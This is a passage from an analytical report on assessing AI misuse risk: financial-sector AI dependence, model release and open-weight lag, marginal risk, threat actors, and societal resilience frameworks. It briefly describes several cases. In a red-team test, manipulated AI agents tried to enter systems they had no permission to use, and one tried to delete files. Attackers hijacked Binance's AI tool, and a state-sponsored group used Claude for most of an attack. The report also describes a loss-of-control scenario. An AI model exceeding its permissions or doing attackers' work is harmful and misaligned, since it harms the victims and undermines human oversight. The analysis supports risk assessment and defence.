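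The FSB's report was fairly reassuring about criticality, because firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material. But in the fourth UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), more than half of the highly material systems involved third-party AI, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

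The 16% and 53% figures are shares of different groups of systems, so the gap between them doesn't measure a rise. If 40 of 100 AI systems come from third parties, 20 are highly material and 10 are both, then those same 10 systems make up 25% of the third-party systems and 50% of the highly material ones. Measuring the change since 2024 would require a 2024 figure calculated on the same basis as the 2026 one. The 53% is worrying enough without the comparison, since it concerns the systems that firms themselves consider most important.

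Officials became more concerned during 2026. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for resilience among critical technology suppliers in a published letter (FSB, 2026). Seers, reporting on the letter for Reuters, wrote that Bailey thought dependence on a few powerful technology companies could undermine confidence across the market. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group attributed concentration to how AI is supplied, particularly models and computing power, for which there are few alternatives. The group relied partly on a survey of its members' own professional network, so its data are less convincing than its explanation.

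Britain can designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under financial regulators' oversight. In April, members of parliament complained that these powers were not being used, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) reports that the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July. All four sell cloud services, so the list covers computing infrastructure better than it covers AI models. UK Finance, a trade association, notes that other suppliers also matter and that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

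### When adoption strengthens defence

Adopting AI often reduces risk, though the discussion so far has treated it as adding to risk. A bank without AI may miss fraud that a better-equipped bank would stop. The FSB's consultation report therefore asks firms to also consider the risks of not adopting AI. In INFORM's terms, a fraud detector lowers vulnerability but also adds a new dependence.

The report describes a large international bank that built an AI agent to spot new patterns of fraud. The agent proposes rules for blocking suspicious payments, and human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier. The comparison has no control group, and fraudsters may have moved to other banks, in which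 case the ecosystem gained less than the bank did. The arrangement is still sensible, because analysts can reject a bad rule before it blocks anyone's card.

Another bank used machine learning to warn of trouble in loans to small businesses. In 2022 the system identified, at least three months in advance, more than 95% of the loans that went bad, and over 80% of the borrowers it flagged as at risk avoided default. The first figure is hard to judge without a false alarm rate, which the case study doesn't include, because a system that flagged every borrower would catch every bad loan. The second figure includes some borrowers who would have recovered without help. The case study does show that lending, the standard example of a risky use of AI, can also be a protective use when the model prompts a conversation with a borrower instead of deciding the loan.

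Defensive tools need access to the systems they defend, and attackers may want that access. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer. Testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB included the test in its final report on sound practices in October 2026. The report recommends human oversight in proportion to an agent's autonomy, but its twelve practices are voluntary.

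### The Binance theft

A few weeks later, attackers used a victim's own AI tool in a real theft. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). Futurism's November account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

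People disagree about how much AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool, which the attackers hijacked, and that the other steps needed no AI. The second claim is hard to dispute, because fake recruiters and patient preparation were familiar long before chatbots.

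It is unclear how much Binance's AI tool contributed to the loss. If the attackers could have reached the money just as easily through a stolen employee account, Binance might have lost the same amount without the tool. If the tool had access that no single employee had, adopting it may have made the theft possible. An incident database that recorded only an "AI-enabled attack" would hide this distinction. It might also encourage governments to focus on the attackers' models when restricting the victim's would be more useful.

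The theft supports measuring autonomy and access more than it supports counting adopters. A survey of how widely AI is used would have recorded Binance as one more firm that uses it, and tests of the best hacking models would have missed its internal tool. An assessor needed to know which systems the tool could reach, whose instructions it would follow and whether a person had to approve its actions. Among the FSB's proposed indicators, banks' maps of the connections their critical operations depend on come closest to measuring access, but those maps come from principles for banks, and Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange.

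## Tracking how models are released and who can misuse them

Most people who misuse AI don't need to break in, as the attackers who hijacked Binance's AI tool did. They can use a model that its developer has released through an app or as a downloadable file. The release method affects who can use the model, whether anyone can monitor them, and whether the developer can withdraw it.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

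*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides model release, often described as either open or closed, into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman based the scale on releases between 2018 and 2022 and found that, across the scale, greater openness lets outsiders study and audit a system better but makes its risks harder to control.

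Later that year the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used this scale to study which risks grow with access. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) set out seven levels of access and worked with a group of experts to judge six kinds of risk at each. They judged that wider access increases malicious use, non-compliance with safeguards and laws, loss of human oversight, and the danger from abilities the developer didn't foresee. The risk of reinforcing social bias rises and falls along the scale. Brammer acknowledges that the group sometimes relied on opinion where evidence was missing, so the work is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

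The main release practices differ as follows:

| Practice | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Selected staff | Yes | Yes |
| Staged release | A group that grows over time | Yes, until the weights go out | Yes, until the weights go out |
| App or website | Anyone with an account, sometimes for a fee | Yes | Yes |
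| Programming interface (API) | Customers, who connect their own software to the model | Mostly, though the customer's own users are harder to see | Yes |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | No | No |
| Open download | Anyone | No | No |

Charging for access adds a modest barrier to misuse. A payment gives the developer some evidence of who the user is, and a high price discourages large-scale abuse, although criminals can use stolen cards or free trial credits. Developers can also release only some of a model's capabilities. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biology functions of its most capable model from general access.

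Staged release gives a developer time to look for problems. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms during that time. The approach fails if the weights leak early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked a week after it began taking requests.

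Theft could likewise turn a closed model into an open one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but warns that current security may not stop the most sophisticated attackers. An assessor therefore needs to know both a company's release policy and how well it guards its weights.

A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every user at once. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can publish a corrected version but can't make them install it. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations think tank, points out that users can even weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt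 a model to their own work.

Not everyone who can download a model can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that access also depends on resources, on how easy a model is to use, and on whether it suits the user's purpose, for instance by working in the right language. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, while a small model that imitated DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer.

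People without the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a company to run it for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. These companies could watch for abuse, but publishing the weights ends monitoring of people who run the model themselves, a group that probably includes the most careful criminals.

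### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the time between a closed model first reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula:

Lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was further behind the best closed model than the 3.4-month lag might suggest.

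The lag also grows between releases. If an open-weight model arrives three months behind and no better one follows for four months, the best open-weight model is seven months behind by then. Lag estimates made on a release day therefore tend to be lower than averages over a longer period.

In the newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can finish.

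Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Open-weight developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

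It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months in October 2025, so the lag had widened slightly by May. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended a trend line on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On 3 December, Raschka's best open-weight model was still three months behind.

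Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as it takes open-weight models to match a closed model's skill. Suppose a closed model becomes the first that can imitate a bank customer in live conversation, and its developer blocks such requests. An open-weight model with the same skill arrives four months later. If banks need nine months to replace their telephone checks, their customers will be exposed for five months. The developer could give banks more time by warning them as soon as it finds the skill in internal tests.

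This calculation assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold. An attacker who can jailbreak the closed model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one, so defenders may have no time against the most skilled criminals. Defenders also need to know the lag for the capability that worries them, which could be much longer or shorter than the average. None of the estimates above is specific to biological weapons.

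A steady lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, a lag of six to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can (2^(6.5/4) ≈ 3.1). It also means open-weight models will be able to handle those longer tasks about half a year from now.

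### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. In the case of voice fraud, an assessor would take these steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how, such as a gang that calls elderly customers in a relative's voice.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models, including fraud by human impersonators.
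3. Examine existing defences, such as banks that ring customers back.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk after those defences have done their work.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used the framework to examine earlier studies of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Many of the studies skipped steps in the framework. A study might show that a model could write a convincing phishing email without testing whether spam filters would stop it, or that a model gave dangerous biological information without testing whether a search engine gave the same answers. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too limited to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. Skipped steps also explained some of the disagreement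 about open models, since people who skipped different steps could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Limited evidence of added risk does not show that the added risk is small, and assessments using the framework did not always support open release. In the researchers' preliminary assessments, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image generators had made such abuse much easier, and defences were poor.

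The framework has held up better than the reassuring conclusions some readers drew from it. AISI's virus-protocol study has shown that a leading model can help novices far more than the internet alone, whereas in 2024 people could plausibly argue that language models offered little more than an internet search. The 2024 assessment of software flaws also needs redoing, because models could barely find such flaws then and can now carry out long simulated attacks.

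Stronger open-weight models also make the choice of baseline more important. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time with the internet alone, 20% with the best existing open-weight model, and 24% with a new one. The new model adds 4 percentage points over the existing model and 19 over the internet alone. The 4-point figure is the right one for deciding whether this release makes things worse, and the 19-point figure shows how much open-weight models have raised novices' success rate overall.

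A developer that looks only at the marginal risk of each release can approve every one while the total risk climbs. If each of twelve successive models raises the risk by 10% over the one before, the risk ends up about three times as high as at the start (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). Bengio and colleagues, including Kapoor and Bommasani, warn of this compounding. One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, and report the change in risk since then alongside the marginal risk of each release.

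### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. They can study its internal workings, repeat one another's tests and publish results that would embarrass the developer. Outsiders who study a closed model usually see only its answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds that openness lets communities judge safety by their own languages and cultures instead of relying on a few companies.

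Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can use one to search its software for flaws without sending confidential code or patient records to another company. It can also keep the same version for years, so an unexpected update doesn't break its safety checks. François and colleagues cite the American cyber defence agency CISA on the older debate over publishing security tools that attackers could also use. Most security experts concluded that defenders gained more than attackers, who would often have obtained the tools anyway.

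How models are released also affects competition. Solaiman warned in 2023 that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, and banks' growing dependence on a few AI suppliers is one consequence. Open-weight models give customers an alternative. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, says the best open-weight model scores three index points below the best closed model and costs 60% as much. It also gives examples of work with little commercial appeal, such as a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori and a tool that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone.

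These are strong arguments, and for most models they probably outweigh the added risk. They are weakest for biological attacks, where the comparison with security tools doesn't hold. When someone publishes a software flaw, the manufacturer can issue a fix that makes each customer who installs it safer. But a vaccine may take months to develop and distribute, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people before then. Openness could therefore lower the risk of cyberattacks while raising the risk of biological ones.

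Developers may keep much of the benefit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge from the model. CFG proposes that developers open each model only as far as they can show it is safe. A model that could help design a pathogen would face a much harder test than one for cassava diseases, which would pass easily.

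### Scoring capability and availability together

Biology also has many specialised AI tools, which scientists use for work such as designing proteins and vaccines. In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. It is one of the few risk measures that combine what a tool can do with how easily people can get it.

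The researchers defined eight categories of tool, searched for examples and found 1,131 from 76 countries. They then chose 57 that represented the most advanced capabilities. For each of these they assessed the capabilities relevant to misuse, as well as its maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score. RAND rated 28 of the tools red or amber:

| Rating | Recommended response | Tools | Share |
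|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Act to reduce the risk | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Review case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Zakaria (2026), one of the researchers, reports in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that more than 60% of the red tools were open source. Availability is part of the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable closed one, and some of the association comes from the scoring method. The finding still matters because it means nobody can withdraw most of the tools of greatest concern from circulation.

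The index also covers models that capability thresholds for chatbots would miss. Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data, so a threshold on training compute wouldn't catch them. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and most appeared in the 18 months before the research. Many are hard to use without training in biology, but Zakaria warns that a general-purpose AI agent could operate them for a novice. A tool's score could then become outdated without any change to the tool.

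Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the public version doesn't name the 57 tools. This avoids giving would-be attackers a list of tools to look for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. RAND's planned successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, would address this problem with a continuously updated platform that offers public summaries and gives trusted government users more detailed assessments.

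### Actors and what AI gives them

An assessor needs evidence about actors, the people and organisations who might cause harm, because a red rating doesn't show that anyone wants to misuse a tool. The actors' number, motives, skills and resources all matter, and AI can change each of them.

| Feature | How AI can change it | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More people become able to attack | Active ransomware groups; accounts banned for abuse |
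| Motive | Cheaper attempts make smaller targets worthwhile | Criminals' income per victim; political tension |
| Skill | Models explain or carry out the difficult steps | Uplift studies; sophistication of novices' attacks |
| Resources | Agents replace paid helpers | Cost of renting chips; price of criminal tools |

Motive is the hardest to observe. François and colleagues note that a user's intent is hard to discern and can change, so they suggest also considering ability. AI seems more likely to make an existing wish to harm people practical than to create one. If a fraudulent call costs $10 and brings in $4 on average, a criminal who wants money won't make it. At a cost of $1, the same call is profitable. A terrorist or a government may care much less about the cost.

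Skill and motive may also be related, which makes simple estimates of the number of new attackers unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people know how to commit a serious crime and one of them wants to. Another 99,000 lack the knowledge, but one in 200 of them would commit the crime if they could. If 10% of this larger group learn how from a model, 9,900 more people become capable, and about 50 of them are willing. An analyst who assumed that newcomers were as likely to commit the crime as experts would expect only about ten. Such a difference is plausible because years of training may select for people with careers to lose.

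An attacker's resources matter most for attacks that once required a team. A state intelligence service already has skilled staff, so AI may mainly let it attack more targets at once. For a lone criminal, AI may do the programming, translation and negotiation that once required other people. An assessor who tracks only the most sophisticated groups could miss the change in what lone criminals can do, even if that change adds more to total losses.

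### What threat reports and police data miss

Developers' threat reports show most directly how attackers use AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and a ransomware seller who appeared to depend on Claude for the technical work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details that didn't work, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

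OpenAI's reports up to October 2025 were less alarming. The company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024 and found that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. Both accounts can be true, because AI may have greatly changed how a few capable attackers work without much effect on the rest. Models have improved so much since then that neither account is a reliable guide to what attackers can do now.

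A developer can report only the abuse it detects on its own service. It doesn't see people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and it may miss someone who spreads an attack across several companies' models so that each request looks harmless. As open-weight models improve, a fall in the number of banned accounts becomes weaker evidence that misuse has fallen.

Police data come from victims' reports, so they can include crimes committed with any model. But victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic, and many never report the crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024 but sorted them by type of scheme, such as investment fraud, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed. Arrest records are even less complete, because they omit most hackers who work for foreign governments. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal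 misuse of AI is well documented but that systematic data on its extent and severity remain limited.

Comparing the two kinds of data can be more useful than using either alone. If police in several countries recorded more voice-cloning fraud while the big developers banned fewer accounts for it, that would suggest fraudsters were moving to open-weight models. Investigators could test this by recording which software they find on seized computers.

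### Developers as actors

Developers can also increase risk without intending harm. Brammer describes a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut corners on safety to reach the market first. The expert group judged this risk greatest at the highest levels of access because it assumed that the winner takes most of the market. Cloutier and colleagues report fears that cheap, capable open-weight models will destroy the leading closed developers' profit margins, which gives those companies a reason to release better models sooner.

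Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. CFG notes that a free model can attract outside developers and increase demand for a company's other products. Some companies also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses. An assessor can't easily tell which motive matters most, but can track how many weeks a company spends on safety tests, whether it publishes the results, and whether it brings a release forward when a rival announces one.

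Developers vary widely in how cautiously they release models. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might give serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, according to CFG, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check before publishing it. OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model that summer for further safety work.

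When one developer restricts access to a model, access stays limited only while no other developer publishes an equally capable one. Companies' safety practices can therefore improve on average while the danger grows. When assessing misuse, assessors should give the most weight to the least cautious developer among those able to build a dangerous model.

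## Weighing mitigations and social resilience against the factors

An incautious developer's model does less damage in a country where banks check large transfers and the police can freeze stolen money quickly. Assessors allow for such measures by estimating both gross risk, which leaves out a given set of mitigations, and residual risk, which takes them into account.

### From gross to residual risk

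In the fraud example, better voice tools raised losses from $10 million to $75 million a year. Suppose that banks now introduce two defences. They ring customers back before releasing a large transfer, which halves the success rate to 0.15%. They also freeze suspicious accounts within an hour and return whatever is left to the victim, which cuts the average loss by 40%, to $3,000. The calculation becomes:

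2,500 × 2,000 × 0.15% × $3,000 = $22.5 million a year

Call-backs and account freezes together cut the risk by 70%, from a gross risk of $75 million to a residual risk of $22.5 million. The reduction is less than the sum of their separate percentages, 90%, because freezing accounts helps only with the frauds that the call-backs missed. The public is still worse off than before the tools improved, when losses were $10 million. To return to that level, the defences together would have to prevent 87% of the damage.

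The $75 million fraud figure already accounts for some defenses, because the 0.3% success rate reflects customers' suspicion and the checks that banks already had. A gross figure is therefore meaningful only with a list of the mitigations it leaves out. Without that list, an assessor can easily count a safeguard twice. For example, if an index of model risk already credits developers for their safety scores, subtracting the same safeguards again will make the residual risk look too small.

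Real defences sometimes fail. Suppose each of the two has a 20% chance of not working in a given year. The outcome depends on whether they fail independently or together:

| Call-backs | Account freezes | Yearly loss | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | $22.5 million | 64% | 80% |
| Work | Fail | $37.5 million | 16% | 0% |
| Fail | Work | $45 million | 16% | 0% |
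| Fail | Fail | $75 million | 4% | 20% |
| Expected loss | | | $30.6 million | $33 million |

Failing together raises the expected loss by only 8%, but it makes a year with a $75 million loss five times as likely. The defences could fail together if both rely on the same software to flag suspicious transfers and fraudsters learn to get past it. An assessor who compared only the expected losses would barely notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to a bank deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

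Fraudsters can also respond to a defence. If they double their calls to make up for the lower success rate, losses climb back to $45 million. If many give up because the work no longer pays, losses fall below $22.5 million. Either way, the effect a bank measures in the first few months may not last.

### Where a mitigation can act

Call-backs and account freezes come late in a fraud. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace harm from AI through five steps, each of which offers a chance to intervene. A developer builds a capability (development), people gain access to it (diffusion), and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). That use leads to a first harmful event (initial harm), which has further consequences (impact).

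The running example is spear phishing, sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when someone falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses. The impact might then include deaths.

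| Where it acts | Type of intervention | Example from Bernardi and colleagues | Equivalent for voice fraud | Fraud factor it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Development | Make models likelier to refuse harmful requests | Train voice models not to imitate real people | Success rate |
| Access | Diffusion | Release a model in stages | Offer voice cloning only to verified customers | Number of fraudsters |
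| Use | Avoidance | Hide staff names and contact details | Block mass calling from unknown numbers | Attempts per fraudster |
| The target | Defence | Train staff to recognise phishing | Ring customers back | Success rate |
| Recovery | Remedy | Keep misleading documents among the real ones | Freeze the receiving account | Loss per success |

Avoidance can make a harmful act harder to carry out or discourage it through a credible threat of punishment. Bernardi and colleagues class a prison sentence as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the prospect of prison deters people before they act. A measure can therefore affect a different stage of the chain from the one at which it is carried out.

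Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends partly on which harm the assessor chooses as the initial one. Freezing the account is a remedy if the initial harm is the transfer itself, but a defence if it is the customer's lasting loss. Bernardi and colleagues accept that one case can fit the chain in several ways, and advise choosing a specific harm first and arranging the other steps around it. An assessor who wants a figure for residual risk should count the freeze only once.

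Bernardi and colleagues call the last three kinds of intervention adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm from a given capability after it has spread to a given extent. They compare it with climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD has estimated that 27% of climate finance goes to such preparation. They argue that work on advanced AI focuses too much on the first two steps.

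Their reasoning is partly about cost. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to oversee a growing number of smaller developers, perhaps eventually including private individuals. Controls on models and access also block good uses along with bad ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and people working on treatments.

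The chain helps find gaps. If a government spent its whole fraud budget on making models refuse, the table would show that none of this spending reduced the loss after a successful fraud. Considering the later steps can also bring up measures that AI specialists might not think of, such as backup power for hospitals in case of attacks on infrastructure, or rerunning the vote after election manipulation. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun votes for various reasons.

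The scheme fits loss of control less well. In that example, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until nobody can oversee the decisions effectively. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, much as competition authorities break up companies' harmful arrangements. But this assumes people still have the power to remove them. If they have lost it, no remedy is left, so managing the risk depends almost entirely on the earlier steps.

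### Measuring a country's capacity

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. Countries can be slow to adapt. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The paper contains no measure of how resilient a particular country is.

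Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed one. Tests of a model show little about the society that will use it, and the framework is meant to fill that gap with indicators under three headings, or pillars. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources available to respond and recover straight after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce risk over the medium and long term. The prototype deals with two kinds of misuse:

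| Pillar | Indicators for cyberattacks | Indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; population density; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install security fixes | Emergency plans; stocks of medical supplies; training for first responders |
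| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term preparedness planning |

A few vulnerability indicators, such as national income and the quality of the civil service, apply to both kinds of attack. Adaptive capacity also includes measures that change a system more fundamentally, such as using AI to find and repair software flaws across a whole government.

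Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the idea was practical by filling in the table for Australia from public sources. They concluded that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, preparedness training, government cybersecurity and supply of security staff. These suggestions are sensible, and an official could act on them without knowing how likely an attack is. The trial also exposed several problems with the method.

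#### No baseline

Gandhi and colleagues had no standard for what counts as resilient enough and no matching data for other countries. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether a country does better than others. A country can rank highly with a low score. On one measure of responsible biological research, Australia came second in the world with 50%, although it had no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale.

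Indicators of the same thing can also conflict. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. Australia was also in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data without a baseline or a rule for weighing the indicators.

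Some indicators are ambiguous even on their own. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported a cyberattack, compared with about 20% across the OECD. Australian firms may be easier or more attractive targets. They may also be better at noticing attacks, in which case the higher figure would partly reflect a strength.

#### Old and thin data

Many of the figures were out of date. The health security scores were from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Evidence on training for chemical and biological attacks included a 2022 survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held such training in the previous year. For cybersecurity, the researchers found no index with usable detail on its components. They used the number of software developers on GitHub as a proxy for security professionals, though most developers don't work in security.

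Delays in data matter less for some pillars than for others. The number of hospital beds changes little from year to year, so a figure from 2020 may still be roughly right. But the share of organisations that install security fixes promptly could change within months, particularly if AI tools start to find flaws faster than staff can fix them.

#### Overlapping pillars

Hospitals affect both how vulnerable a population is before an attack and how well it copes afterwards. The prototype puts ordinary hospital capacity under vulnerability and emergency services under coping capacity, but in a crisis the same wards and nurses may provide both. A single score that combined the pillars could therefore count the same shortage of nurses twice.

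Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. This would separate the pillars cleanly, since every response would belong to coping or adaptive capacity. They decided the definition would be too hard to apply. Estimating what an epidemic would do in a country with no response is as difficult as estimating fraud in a country with no defences.

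They also gave Australia no overall score, unlike INFORM's developers, who combine a similar set of pillars into one number for each country. That was wise given the data, but it limits how the results can be used. The framework identifies where a country is weak but doesn't estimate how much harm each weakness adds. To use the results in the fraud calculation, an assessor would still need to know how much a given improvement in banks' checks lowers the success rate.

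Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This could work for harms that stay within a country, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. It is riskier for attacks that cross borders. A hacker in a well-defended country can use a lightly restricted model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one, so the developer would have to consider the likely victims' country as well as the user's.

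### Measuring what companies contribute

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) examines how a company's decisions make society more or less resilient, whereas the original framework treats society as the setting for those decisions. It focuses on companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models. These companies choose how much an agent may do without approval, which uses to promote, and how customers can stop the agent when something goes wrong.

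Their version has 16 indicators. Four cover vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys agents and how much authority it gives them. Four cover coping capacity, including ways to halt an agent and repair the harm it has done. The other eight cover adaptive capacity, such as reporting incidents publicly and paying outsiders who find faults. Most come from a list of priority safeguards for agents that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up.

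Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant excerpts under the indicators. Microsoft reported plenty of safety measures that also help sell products, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing capabilities and supplying security tools. The documents were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or reduce its sales, such as emergency shutdown, compensation for people whom agents harm, and firm limits on what Microsoft will deploy.

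The number of matching excerpts was a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, 25, but Microsoft doesn't rule out deploying a model that reaches its critical risk level. Such a model would undergo "further review and mitigations." Error remediation had 15 matches, but the documents mostly use "remediation" in its cybersecurity sense of fixing a technical problem, and contain little about making amends to the people affected.

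Simons and colleagues warn against reading the results as a score. Microsoft may have safeguards it hasn't described, and may not fully apply the ones it has described. The researchers chose Microsoft partly because it publishes unusually detailed material, and a less open company could look worse without being less safe. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would sort the excerpts the same way, or whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer incidents.

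Good risk management inside a company doesn't necessarily help society. Simons and colleagues give the example of a tobacco company that can survive any recession. An AI company could similarly protect itself from lawsuits and outages while encouraging customers to depend on agents they can't easily replace.

### Counting mitigations and measuring their effect

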